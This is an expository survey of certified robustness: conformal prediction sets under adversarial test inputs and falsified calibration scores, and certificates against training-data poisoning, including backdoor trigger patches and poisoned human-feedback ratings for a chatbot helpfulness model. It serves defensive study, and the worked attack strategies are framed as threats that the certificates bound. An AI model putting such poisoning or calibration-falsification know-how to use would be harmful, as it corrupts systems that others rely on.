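The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts from a score $s(x,y)$ that measures how badly label $y$ fits input $x$. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network gives to $y$. The owner computes the true label's score for $n$ labelled examples kept out of training, and takes as threshold $q$ the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

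and $\alpha$ is the permitted error. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at most $q$.

With 999 calibration examples and 10% permitted error, $k$ is 900. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label to which the network gives at least 15% probability. A picture with "dog" at 55%, "wolf" at 30% and "fox" at 10% therefore gets the set {dog, wolf}.

The set covers the true label 90% of the time because of exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples doesn't change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks when it is sorted together with the 999 calibration scores. The set contains the true label if that rank is 900 or lower, because the score is then below the 900th smallest calibration score, and misses it otherwise. So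 the probability of coverage is exactly 900/1,000 without ties, and ties can only raise it.

The proof holds even if the network is inaccurate and the population is unknown. But coverage varies with the calibration sample. For 95 out of 100 samples of 999 examples, it lies between about 88% and 92%, according to the distribution given by Angelopoulos and colleagues. After the owner retrains the network, the old threshold no longer applies. The owner can compute a new one by running the new network on the same 999 calibration examples, provided they were kept out of its training data too.

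### Attacked test inputs

An attacker who alters only the test input breaks exchangeability, because the test score tends to rank higher than the calibration scores. In the example, suppose the attack adds 0.2 to the true label's score. The prediction set then omits the true label if its score started above 0.65, because the new score exceeds the threshold of 0.85. If 200 of the 999 calibration scores lie between 0.65 and 0.85, coverage falls from 90% to about 70%.

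One response is to attack the calibration examples as well. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that attacking the calibration and test examples equally restores exchangeability. When the strengths differ, coverage rises with a stronger calibration attack and falls with a stronger test attack, so one calibration strength can keep coverage near 90% over a range of test strengths. Their experiments used a simple single-step attack. Calibrating with that attack prepares the system for it, but a cleverer attacker working within the same pixel limits may push the scores higher.

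An attack can also make prediction sets too large to be useful without reducing coverage. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that alters a picture until as many wrong labels as possible fit about as well as the true one. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or the permitted error. Because Bao and colleagues attacked both calibration and test pictures, coverage stayed near 90%. But on CIFAR-10, the average set for one classifier grew from 2.0 to 7.3 of the ten labels. For a classifier they trained against this attack, it grew from 1.2 to 3.1.

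### Falsified calibration scores

An attacker with access to the calibration data can weaken the guarantee for every later input. Suppose they replace ten of the 999 scores, all from above the threshold, with very low ones. The 900th smallest score in the altered list is the 890th smallest in the true list, so coverage drops to 890/1,000, or 89%.

No other choice of ten replacements does worse. At least 900 scores in the altered list are at or below the new threshold, and at most ten of those are false, so at least 890 true scores are too. In general, falsifying $K$ scores leaves coverage of at least

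$$\frac{k-K}{n+1}.$$

An owner who expects at most ten false scores can restore the full 90% coverage by using the 910th smallest score instead of the 900th. An unlucky sample can lower coverage by more than the one percentage point the attacker removes, but the attacker's reduction adds to it.

Adding scores does less harm than replacing them. If an attacker adds ten low scores, the list grows to 1,009 and the rule picks the 909th smallest. That is the 899th smallest true score, so coverage falls only to 89.9%. To make the sets useless instead, an attacker would need to replace 100 scores with very high ones, perhaps by mislabelling examples. Only 899 ordinary scores would then remain, so the 900th smallest would be a false one and nearly every label would get into every set.

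### Sets with room for an attack

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the sets so that the guarantee survives any attack up to a stated length $r$:

$$\Pr\big[Y\in C(\tilde X)\big]\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{whenever } \|\tilde X-X\|\le r.$$

The probability is still an average over clean inputs $X$, but the attack on each input may be the worst possible.

The simplest construction uses a Lipschitz constant. If the score has constant $L$, an attack of length $r$ raises the true label's score by at most $Lr$. Adding $Lr$ to the threshold therefore keeps every label that the clean picture's set would have contained. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) did this on ImageNet with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. At radius 0.02 and 10% permitted error, the average set had 111 of the 1,000 labels, and the method took 0.012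 seconds per picture. An earlier method based on smoothing took 7.9 seconds with 1,024 noisy copies and returned all 1,000 labels. Even so, 111 labels is a lot for such a small attack, which is one-seventh the length of the smaller LipNeXt radius.

The owner can also keep the ordinary sets and measure how much coverage an attack could remove. Massena and colleagues do this by taking a fresh batch of labelled examples, computing how far an attack could raise each true label's score, and counting how many labels would still be covered. A binomial bound allows for sampling error, and a union bound makes the result valid for all attack lengths at once. With 5,000 examples and a confidence parameter of one in 10,000, if 85% of the labels would still be covered, coverage under attack is guaranteed to be at least about 82%. This guarantee applies to the particular calibration sample in use, which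 the rank argument alone does not establish. The batch must be fresh, and Massena and colleagues found that two earlier papers had published similar bounds with a subtle overfitting error.

### One noisy copy per picture

Smoothing can protect against larger attacks without thousands of noisy copies. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) add Gaussian noise once to each calibration picture and once to the test picture. Their method, RCP1, then follows the ordinary rule with a smaller permitted error $\alpha'$.

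The added noise is independent for each picture and leaves the examples exchangeable, so a noisy but unattacked test picture gets a correct set with probability at least $1-\alpha'$. Now fix the test picture and the threshold, and let $\beta$ be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the set contains the true label. By the argument behind the smoothing certificate, an attack of length $r$ leaves this probability at

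$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)-r/\sigma\big)$$

or more. Nobody knows $\beta$ for a given picture, but its average is at least $1-\alpha'$. The expression above is a convex function of $\beta$, which means that its average over pictures is at least its value at the average $\beta$. Coverage under attack is therefore at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha')-r/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $1-\alpha$ gives

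$$\alpha'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\big).$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is about $-1.28$. With $r/\sigma=0.28$, the owner calibrates for an error rate of $\Phi(-1.56)$, about 5.9%, and with 999 examples takes the 941st smallest score instead of the 900th. With $r/\sigma=2$, the permitted error $\alpha'$ shrinks to $\Phi(-3.28)$, about 0.05%. Because the rank $k$ can't exceed $n$, the owner then needs at least $1/\alpha'-1$ calibration examples, roughly 2,000. An owner with fewer examples has to return every label.

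Zargarbashi and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, with a target coverage of 90% and $\sigma=0.5$. The coverage figures are for unattacked images, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Radius | Error used in calibration | Average set size | Coverage | Sets with at most five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 8.1% | 14 | 92.1% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 34 | 96.4% | 29% |
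| 0.50 | 1.1% | 98 | 98.9% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.27% | 275 | 99.8% | 6% |
| 1.00 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the average prediction set contained 2.7 of the ten labels at radius 0.06 and 5.3 at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75 it contained all ten, because the calibration sample had only about 205 pictures and the formula requires about 370.

RCP1 saves much computation. With a large image model, it processed 5,000 ImageNet pictures in under three minutes, while a rival method that needs 128 noisy copies to produce sets of similar size took almost six hours. The rival method can produce smaller sets than RCP1 if it uses more copies. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, its sets were 1.8 labels larger than RCP1's with 50 copies, but 0.3 labels smaller with 200.

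The guarantee depends on fresh noise that the attacker can't predict. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed. Prediction sets for the same picture also vary more between runs than with the rival method, so an attacker who can resubmit a picture may be able to keep trying until the set omits the correct label.

### From missed labels to other losses

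Conformal risk control extends the rank argument to failures that come in degrees. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$, between 0 and 1, where a higher setting $\lambda$ makes the system more cautious and never increases the loss. The owner picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the test example. With 999 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the calibration losses can total at most 99. If each loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, this allows 99 misses, the same number as setting the threshold at the 900th smallest score.

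The RCP1 experiments applied this to street scenes, where the loss was the share of a car's pixels that the system failed to mark. When the permitted loss was 15%, allowing for attacks of length 0.06 enlarged the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the picture. The same rule can be used to decide when a language model may stop reasoning.

### A cheap test in place of a certificate

The most direct use of risk control against attacks is to decide when an owner can skip an expensive certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that runs the network on one noisy copy and approves the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds $\lambda$. Their method, ProxC, guarantees that

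$$\Pr\big[\text{the attack changed the label, and the test approves it}\big]\le\alpha$$

for any attack within radius $r$.

ProxC can be calibrated even though nobody sees the clean picture at test time. If the full certificate would hold for the clean picture, no attack within the radius can change the label, so only pictures without a certificate can cause a false approval. The owner therefore runs the full certificate on a few hundred clean calibration pictures, which need no labels, and counts how often the quick test approves a noisy copy of an uncertified one. The permitted rate is again $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma)$. For $\alpha=0.05$, $r=0.14$ and $\sigma=0.5$ it is 2.7%, so with 500 calibration pictures the test may approve at most 12 uncertified ones.

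For ImageNet at these settings, Zargarbashi and colleagues compare ordinary smoothing with two versions of ProxC. The standalone version uses only the quick test, while the fallback version also runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects a picture. The certified ratio is the share of pictures that a method approves, whether or not the label is correct. The error is the share of all pictures that the quick test approves but the full certificate does not.

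| Method | Guarantee | Certified ratio | Error | Passes for the certificate | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | pointwise | 70.06% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC, standalone | marginal | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, fallback | marginal | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

The total includes 50 passes for the majority vote that chooses the label, so smoothing needs 39 times as many passes as the standalone version, not 1,950 times as many. The extra 2.29 points that the fallback version appears to certify over smoothing are exactly the unsupported approvals.

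The fallback saves less computation as the radius grows. At radius 0.25, the quick test rejected 51% of pictures and total computation fell by a factor of 1.9. At radius 0.5, it rejected 75% and the factor was 1.3. These are averages over ordinary pictures, and an attacker who sends inputs that the quick test rejects can force the full computation every time.

Calibration takes comparatively little computation. Certifying 500 pictures requires a million passes through the network, and the standalone version saves that many after about 513 test pictures. An owner who updates the network has to repeat the calibration, since both the certificates and the confidence scores were computed with the old network.

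### What the average hides

Smoothing keeps the chance of a false certificate at 0.001 or less for every picture, whereas a marginal guarantee allows a much higher chance for individual pictures. The low-compute test may approve one altered picture nearly every time, as long as such pictures are rare in the population. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker alters pictures but can't influence which clean pictures arrive, so the guarantee doesn't cover Goodfellow's attack of resubmitting a known mistake.

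The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. The standalone version approves 56% of pictures, so up to 9% of its approvals could be false without violating the guarantee. In the experiment, the certificate did not support 4% of approvals.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of all approvals lacked support, but the rate for cats and deer was 12% each. The unsupported approvals clustered just above the threshold. Pictures with a confidence between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error of 10% to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the most confident tenth.

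Calibrating each class separately would fix the imbalance between classes, but it takes far more data. At radius 0.25, ProxC needs at least 62 calibration pictures before it can approve anything. Calibrating ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately would therefore take at least 62,000 pictures, each of which needs a full certificate.

The error also depends on which pictures happen to be drawn for calibration. In 500 random draws of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.25, the error averaged 1.58%, just under the permitted 1.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so many individual draws must have exceeded the limit. Under real attacks the error was comfortably below the limit, because attacks fail on many uncertified pictures. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with a method designed to defeat smoothing, the average rate of false approvals stayed below 1% at every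 radius above zero.

A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for auditing a large dataset or filtering a stream of ordinary uploads. It is poorly suited to a face-recognition lock, where a single false approval can let an intruder in.

### A bound for any sequence

Exchangeability fails in a data stream whose population drifts, even without an attacker. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without it by adjusting the permitted error after each answer. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give the rule as

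$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger, while a success makes it slightly smaller. After $T$ steps,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof starts by adding up the updates, which shows that the gap on the left equals $|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$. When $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the set contains every label, so the next answer can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. When $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next answer must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. $\alpha_t$ therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The proof makes no assumptions about probability, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adaptive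 adversary.

With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is $0.91/100$, so the error rate lies between 9.1% and 10.9%. After only 1,000 steps, it could still be as high as 19.1%. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, so starting from $\alpha_t=0.1$, an attacker can force at most 12 misses in a row before the set includes every label.

But a system can satisfy the bound and still be useless. Repeating nine full sets followed by one empty set gives exactly 10% error on any data. The rule can settle into this pattern. Suppose a broken network gives every label the same score, so that the set is full whenever $\alpha_t$ is below 1 and empty otherwise. Starting at 0.1, $\alpha_t$ rises by 0.001 a step and reaches 1 after 900 full sets. One empty set then lowers it by 0.009, nine full sets bring it back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

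Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, require a 10% error rate separately for each threshold the method uses. This rules out mixing full and empty sets to reach 10% on average, because full sets are never wrong and empty sets always are. The guarantee also holds within groups of inputs that the owner names in advance, and it too allows for an adversarial sequence. It doesn't ensure small sets if the network is poor.

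Lin, Dutta and colleagues tackle that problem by combining the adaptive rule with incremental training. Their monitor predicts whether a car is about to collide with something. Under unfamiliar conditions, the adaptive rule alone makes the monitor so cautious that it raises false alarms, so they add predictors trained on the new conditions. In two case studies with racing cars, the combination still caught most violations and lost less precision. The long-run bound still holds after such updates, because its proof makes no assumption about the model.

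The rule requires the true answer after every prediction. If an attacker falsifies 2% of those answers, the bound still holds for the reported error rate, but the real error rate may be two percentage points higher.

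## A model retrained on data an attacker can write

An attacker who can write training data can change the model itself, whereas falsified calibration scores only move a threshold. Many systems learn from web pages, product reviews or user feedback, which almost anyone can supply. The owner can't inspect millions of items, and a filter built for known attacks gives no guarantee against new ones. A poisoning certificate proves that a particular prediction would have been the same without the attacker's items, as long as the attacker supplied no more than a stated number.

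### A vote among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a certificate by limiting how much of the system one training item can reach:

1. Compute a hash of each item, a number that depends only on the item's own content, and use it to assign the item to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Run all $k$ models on a new input and return the label with the most votes.

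Adding or deleting an item changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning label $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction survives any

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival label would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models give "dog" 35 votes, "wolf" 10 and other labels 5. A poisoned item that turns a "dog" vote into a "wolf" vote narrows the gap by two, so twelve such items leave "dog" ahead by 23 to 22. A thirteenth could reverse the result. Altering an item counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. "Dog" is therefore certain to stay ahead only if the attacker alters no more than six items.

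This certificate is pointwise and has no confidence parameter, since nothing in the proof is random. It holds even if the attacker knows the hash and places every item where it does the most harm. The owner computes it from the votes of the current models, which may already be poisoned. It then guarantees that if the attacker supplied at most twelve items, the answer would still be "dog" with all of them removed.

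The hash must depend only on the item. If the owner assigned items to parts by order of arrival, one insertion could move every later item to a different part. For the same reason, Levine and Feizi sort the items within each part before training and fix the random seeds.

Some attackers also add a trigger to the test input, such as a small patch that poisoned models have learned to associate with one label. The certificate then guarantees that the altered input gets the label that clean models would give it. That label can still be wrong if the patch causes clean models to misclassify the input too.

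### Certified numbers

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Training data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 items | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
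| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 items | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 items | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The tolerance cannot exceed half the number of parts, so certifying a large tolerance requires many parts. But each model then learns from fewer examples, and on the harder tasks the models' votes are more divided. The tolerance of nine changes on CIFAR-10 is 0.018% of its 50,000 training examples, compared with 0.85% for the digits.

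Certificates are much larger when the attacker can falsify labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 false labels.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could use a different set of poisoned items for each test picture. A real attacker has to use one set for all the pictures, so the total damage may be smaller than the table allows.

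### Updates and queries

When a new item arrives, the owner retrains only the model for its part. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, training one model took 1.5 minutes, compared with about 75 minutes for all of them. The saving shrinks when items arrive in batches, because the hash spreads them across parts. A batch of 50 new items includes items for about 32 of the 50 parts on average.

The vote gap also bounds the effect of the owner's own updates. After a vote of 35 to 10, the owner can add or delete any twelve items and retrain the affected parts, and the answer for that input is guaranteed to stay "dog". A single network retrained on all the data has no votes, so its owner needs another way to bound the effect of an update, such as tracking every value the parameters could reach during training.

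Most of the computation happens at query time, because every query needs 50 model runs. Running the models in parallel shortens the wait, but one slow server then delays the whole query.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced the computation by using narrower layers in larger ensembles. The computation in most networks grows with the square of the layer width, so dividing the width by $\sqrt k$ should keep the total for $k$ models roughly constant. On 1.28 million ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, training 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model. Classifying 50,000 pictures took the 16 narrow models 77.9 seconds, 5.7 times as long as the 13.6 seconds for one wide model, whereas 16 wide models would take about 16 times as long.

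Accuracy fell sharply as the number of parts grew. The single model got 52.5% of pictures right, compared with 35.9% for three parts and 18.3% for 16. Sixteen parts can tolerate at most eight changes, even if the vote is unanimous, so splitting a task with 1,000 classes this way gives up a lot of accuracy for a very small guarantee.

A fixed tolerance also becomes a smaller share of the data as the stream grows. Twelve items are 0.024% of 50,000 and 0.0024% of 500,000. An attacker who writes one item in every thousand exceeds a tolerance of twelve after about 13,000 items, and the certificate then no longer applies.

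The owner can add parts as the data grow. With 500 parts and 500,000 items, a vote of 350 to 100 tolerates at least 124 changes, about the same share as before. Each query then needs 500 model runs, and changing the number of parts reassigns the items, so the owner must retrain every model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate model needs $n$ clean examples, the most poisoned items any method can tolerate among $N$ is roughly $N/n$. If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

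### Poisoned items that don't change a vote

In practice, one poisoned item often isn't enough to change a model's vote, although the formula assumes it always is. Wang and Feizi put a black square on 32 ImageNet training pictures and gave them all the same false label. The single model then gave that label to 70% of test pictures with the square, but the 16-part ensemble gave it to only 23%, even though 32 items is far more than its certificate covers. With 384 altered pictures, both figures exceeded 97%.

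Researchers have since tried to prove some of this extra resistance. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item to train several models, whose training sets overlap. A poisoned item can then affect several votes, but some of those models may not have voted for the winner anyway, and the new bound accounts for this.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. Suppose each of the 35 "dog" models needs at least three, and a false label affects only one part. To change 13 votes, the attacker then needs at least 39 false labels instead of 13. In the paper's experiments with robust models, ensembles with few parts gave stronger guarantees than heavily divided ones. Some single models were more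 robust than their ensembles suggested, so splitting the data isn't always worthwhile. The exact calculation covers only false labels and applies to sufficiently wide networks.

### Certificates for ordinary gradient training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single network without changing how the owner trains it. Gradient training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how a small change in every parameter would affect the error, and moves the parameters a short step in the average direction that reduces it. Alongside this process, Sosnin and colleagues keep an interval for every parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached under a permitted attack. For each batch, the method

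1. bounds each example's gradient over all the parameter values inside the current intervals;
2. replaces up to $n$ of these gradients with the worst ones the attacker could cause;
3. moves the ends of each interval by the largest and smallest possible average steps.

If every network within the final intervals labels a picture "dog", no permitted attack could have changed that answer. The procedure usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, and the finished system answers each query with only one model run.

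The intervals keep widening, which makes the bounds less useful. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, each batch has 100 examples, and the owner clips every gradient to lie between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls one example per batch can move the average gradient anywhere within a range 0.02 wide. Each interval therefore grows by at least 0.002 per step and by at least 2 over 1,000 steps. It never shrinks, even though clean data in a real run would often pull the parameter back. The method also assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no actual attack could achieve. Useful bounds therefore tend to need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual.

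In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues took a network that recognised eye disease in retinal scans and trained its last layer on a rare condition it had not seen. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new condition. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 scans per batch could have false labels. On handwritten digits with false labels, however, the method never beat partition aggregation with 3,000 models.

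The limit $n$ applies to each batch, not to the whole training set, so an attacker may reach it at every step. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) later obtained tighter intervals with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, and extended the approach to the removal of training data.

### Attacks limited in time

Limiting the number of poisoned items makes little sense when an attacker can post thousands for almost nothing. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit the time of the attack, measured by its earliness (how long ago it began) or its duration (the time between its first and last poisoned items). They assume the attacker can't forge the date on which an item became available.

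In their method, temporal aggregation, the owner trains one new model per period on the data from the last $n$ periods, and the latest $k$ models vote. Suppose the periods are months, each model learns from three months of data, and all of the latest 25 models vote "dog". An attack that began within the last 12 months can have affected at most 12 models, so "dog" still wins with at least 13 votes. An attack that lasted ten months and then stopped can also have affected at most 12, because its last items stay in the training window for two more months. Both guarantees hold no matter how many items the attacker wrote.

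This suits regular updates, since the owner trains only one model a month. The models do worse on rare topics and old knowledge, though, because each is trained on only a short stretch of data. The certificate also gives no protection against an attacker who has been poisoning the data continuously for the past 13 months.

### An attacker who watches each update

The proof for partition aggregation covers every possible set of twelve items, including one that an attacker chose step by step while watching the model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) understates this guarantee when it describes earlier certificates as limited to static adversaries. The proof assumes that the attack doesn't change what honest users send, but they might send different data if the model visibly changed. A larger problem is that, if data keeps arriving indefinitely, an attacker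 who supplies a constant share of it will eventually exceed any fixed number of items.

Bose and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's share of the stream. At each step, the learner updates its parameters $\theta$ using one item $z$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,z_t).$$

With probability $p$, the attacker chooses $z_t$ from a permitted set after seeing everything so far. Otherwise, $z_t$ is a random honest item. The next parameters depend only on the current ones and the new item, so learning is a Markov process that the attacker partly controls. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of some loss $\ell(\theta)$.

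Nobody can check every strategy separately, but one can bound them all with an auxiliary function $V(\theta)$. For any $V$ that stays bounded on average, the long-run loss is at most

$$C=\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[V(\theta_{t+1})\mid\theta_t=\theta,\ z^{\text{adv}}=z\big]+\ell(\theta)-V(\theta)\Big\},$$

where $z^{\text{adv}}$ is the item that the attacker would submit. Bose and colleagues derive this from duality in linear programming, but a direct argument also works. By the definition of $C$, the loss at each step is at most $C$ plus the expected fall in $V$. Summed over $T$ steps, the falls cancel except for the first and last values of $V$, and dividing by $T$ makes those negligible. The choice of $V$ affects only how tight the bound is, so the owner can search for the $V$ with the smallest $C$.

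### Estimating an average under attack

Suppose the honest data have mean 0 and variance 1, the attacker supplies 1% of the items, and none of them may lie more than 10 units from the true mean. After each item, the owner moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\theta_t+\eta z_t.$$

If the attacker always submits 10, the average item is $0.01\times10=0.1$, so the estimate settles around 0.1. The learning rate $\eta$ determines how fast this happens but doesn't change the final shift. No adaptive strategy can shift the long-run average further, because with $\ell(\theta)=\theta$ and $V(\theta)=\theta/\eta$, the expression in braces reduces to $0.01z$, which is at most 0.1.

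Watching the learner does help if the attacker cares about squared error, the loss that Bose and colleagues use. It grows with random movement as well as with the average shift, and an attacker can increase it by always pushing the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong. At $\eta=0.1$, the squared error is 0.053 without an attack and 0.114 if the attacker always submits 10. With $V(\theta)=6\theta^2$, the expression in braces becomes

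$$-0.14\,\theta^2+0.0108\,\theta z+0.06\,(0.99+0.01z^2),$$

whose largest value is 0.140. So the best adaptive strategy can add at most 0.026 to the damage done by the constant one. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces the error from the constant attack to 0.020, but half of that is the square of the 0.1 shift, which no learning rate removes.

The bound assumes that the attacker can't choose when to write. Each item has the same 1% chance of being poisoned, independently of the others. If the attacker could save up ten items and submit them in a row, the estimate would jump from 0 to about 6.5 at $\eta=0.1$. Even without such bursts, a long-run average is a poor guide to the error at any one moment.

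As a defence, Bose and colleagues add random noise to each update and report much lower error with it in tests on 20-dimensional data. Their theory doesn't explain this result. The noise only adds a positive term to the bound, so the certificate is smallest without noise.

### Linear classifiers and human feedback

The second case Bose and colleagues could compute is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. Training minimises the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so a certified average loss of 0.3 caps the long-run error rate at 30%. Training also penalises large weights, which keeps the parameters bounded whatever the attacker submits.

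They chose the learning rate and the weight penalty on some pairs of digits, such as 4 against 9, and then tested the classifier on 1 against 7 with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned. They ran similar tests on pictures of clothes and on CIFAR-10. The loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificate, as it must if the proof is correct. The gap might mean the bound is loose or the attacks were weak. Poorly chosen settings gave both high certificates and high losses, so the certificate is useful for choosing between settings even when it is loose.

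In another experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a linear model to predict how helpful people would find a chatbot's answers. Companies use such predictions to train language models, and some of the ratings behind them come from the public. A fixed language model turned each answer into features. Only the linear layer learned from the ratings, and the certificate covers only that layer. They leave deep networks to future work, so the framework cannot yet certify a whole language model that keeps learning from its users.

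### The limit set by malicious noise

Some damage is unavoidable for any learner. Kearns and Li studied this in the 1980s in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, where each training example has a probability $\beta$ of coming from an adversary who may choose it freely. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

except for trivially simple tasks, however much data or computation it uses.

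With $\beta=1\%$, the limit is $1/99$, or about 1.01%. To see why, suppose a rare kind of mushroom makes up one in 99 honest examples, and the learner has no prior information about whether it is edible. Correctly labelled honest examples of it make up $0.99\times1/99=1\%$ of the stream. The attacker controls another 1% and uses it to submit the same mushroom with the opposite label. Half the labels on that mushroom are then wrong, and the learner receives the same mixture whether the mushroom is edible or poisonous. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on one in 99 honest inputs.

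More data can't resolve this ambiguity, because the amount of poisoned data grows with the stream. Guarantees for a constant share of poisoned data can therefore bound the damage but can't establish that the error will shrink to zero.

### Continual learning with poisoned tasks

In continual learning, a model learns from a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, and usually can't go back to earlier data. Regularization, a common approach, penalises each update for moving too far from the previous parameters. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when such a method still converges to the right parameters under attack as the number of tasks $T$ grows. They distinguish attacks by how many tasks are affected, how large the changes to the data are, and whether those changes have a non-zero mean, which shifts the data pattern.

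| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Shift in the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fraction | bounded | yes | no convergence guarantee |
| Constant fraction | grows at least in proportion to $T$ | yes or no | no convergence guarantee |
| Fixed number | any | yes or no | task-to-task verification converges |
| Constant fraction | bounded | no | robust feature defence converges |

The proof of the two negative results uses a model with one parameter, whose true value is $w^*$. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of it, and the update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new measurement:

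$$w_t-w^*=c_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*)+(1-c_t)(\text{noise}_t+\text{attack}_t).$$

The strength of the regularization determines $c_t$, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement. If the effect of the starting value fades to zero over the updates, the average error tends to $\Delta$. Otherwise, the initial error never disappears, even without an attack.

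In attacks without a shift, the attacker adds zero-mean noise with variance proportional to $T$. Averaging $T$ measurements reduces the variance by at most a factor of $T$, so a constant error remains.

The shifted attack in this proof poisons every task, which makes the stream identical to an honest one whose true value is $w^*+\Delta$, so no method could find $w^*$. At a poisoned share of 1%, the choice of method matters a great deal. In the earlier example, averaging gave a shift of 0.1, which would grow without limit as the attacker moved the points further away. If the honest data were normally distributed, the median of all past items would shift by at most about 0.013, however far away the poisoned points were. The median still wouldn't converge to the exact value, and computing it requires past data, which this family of updates doesn't store.

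### Two defences and their assumptions

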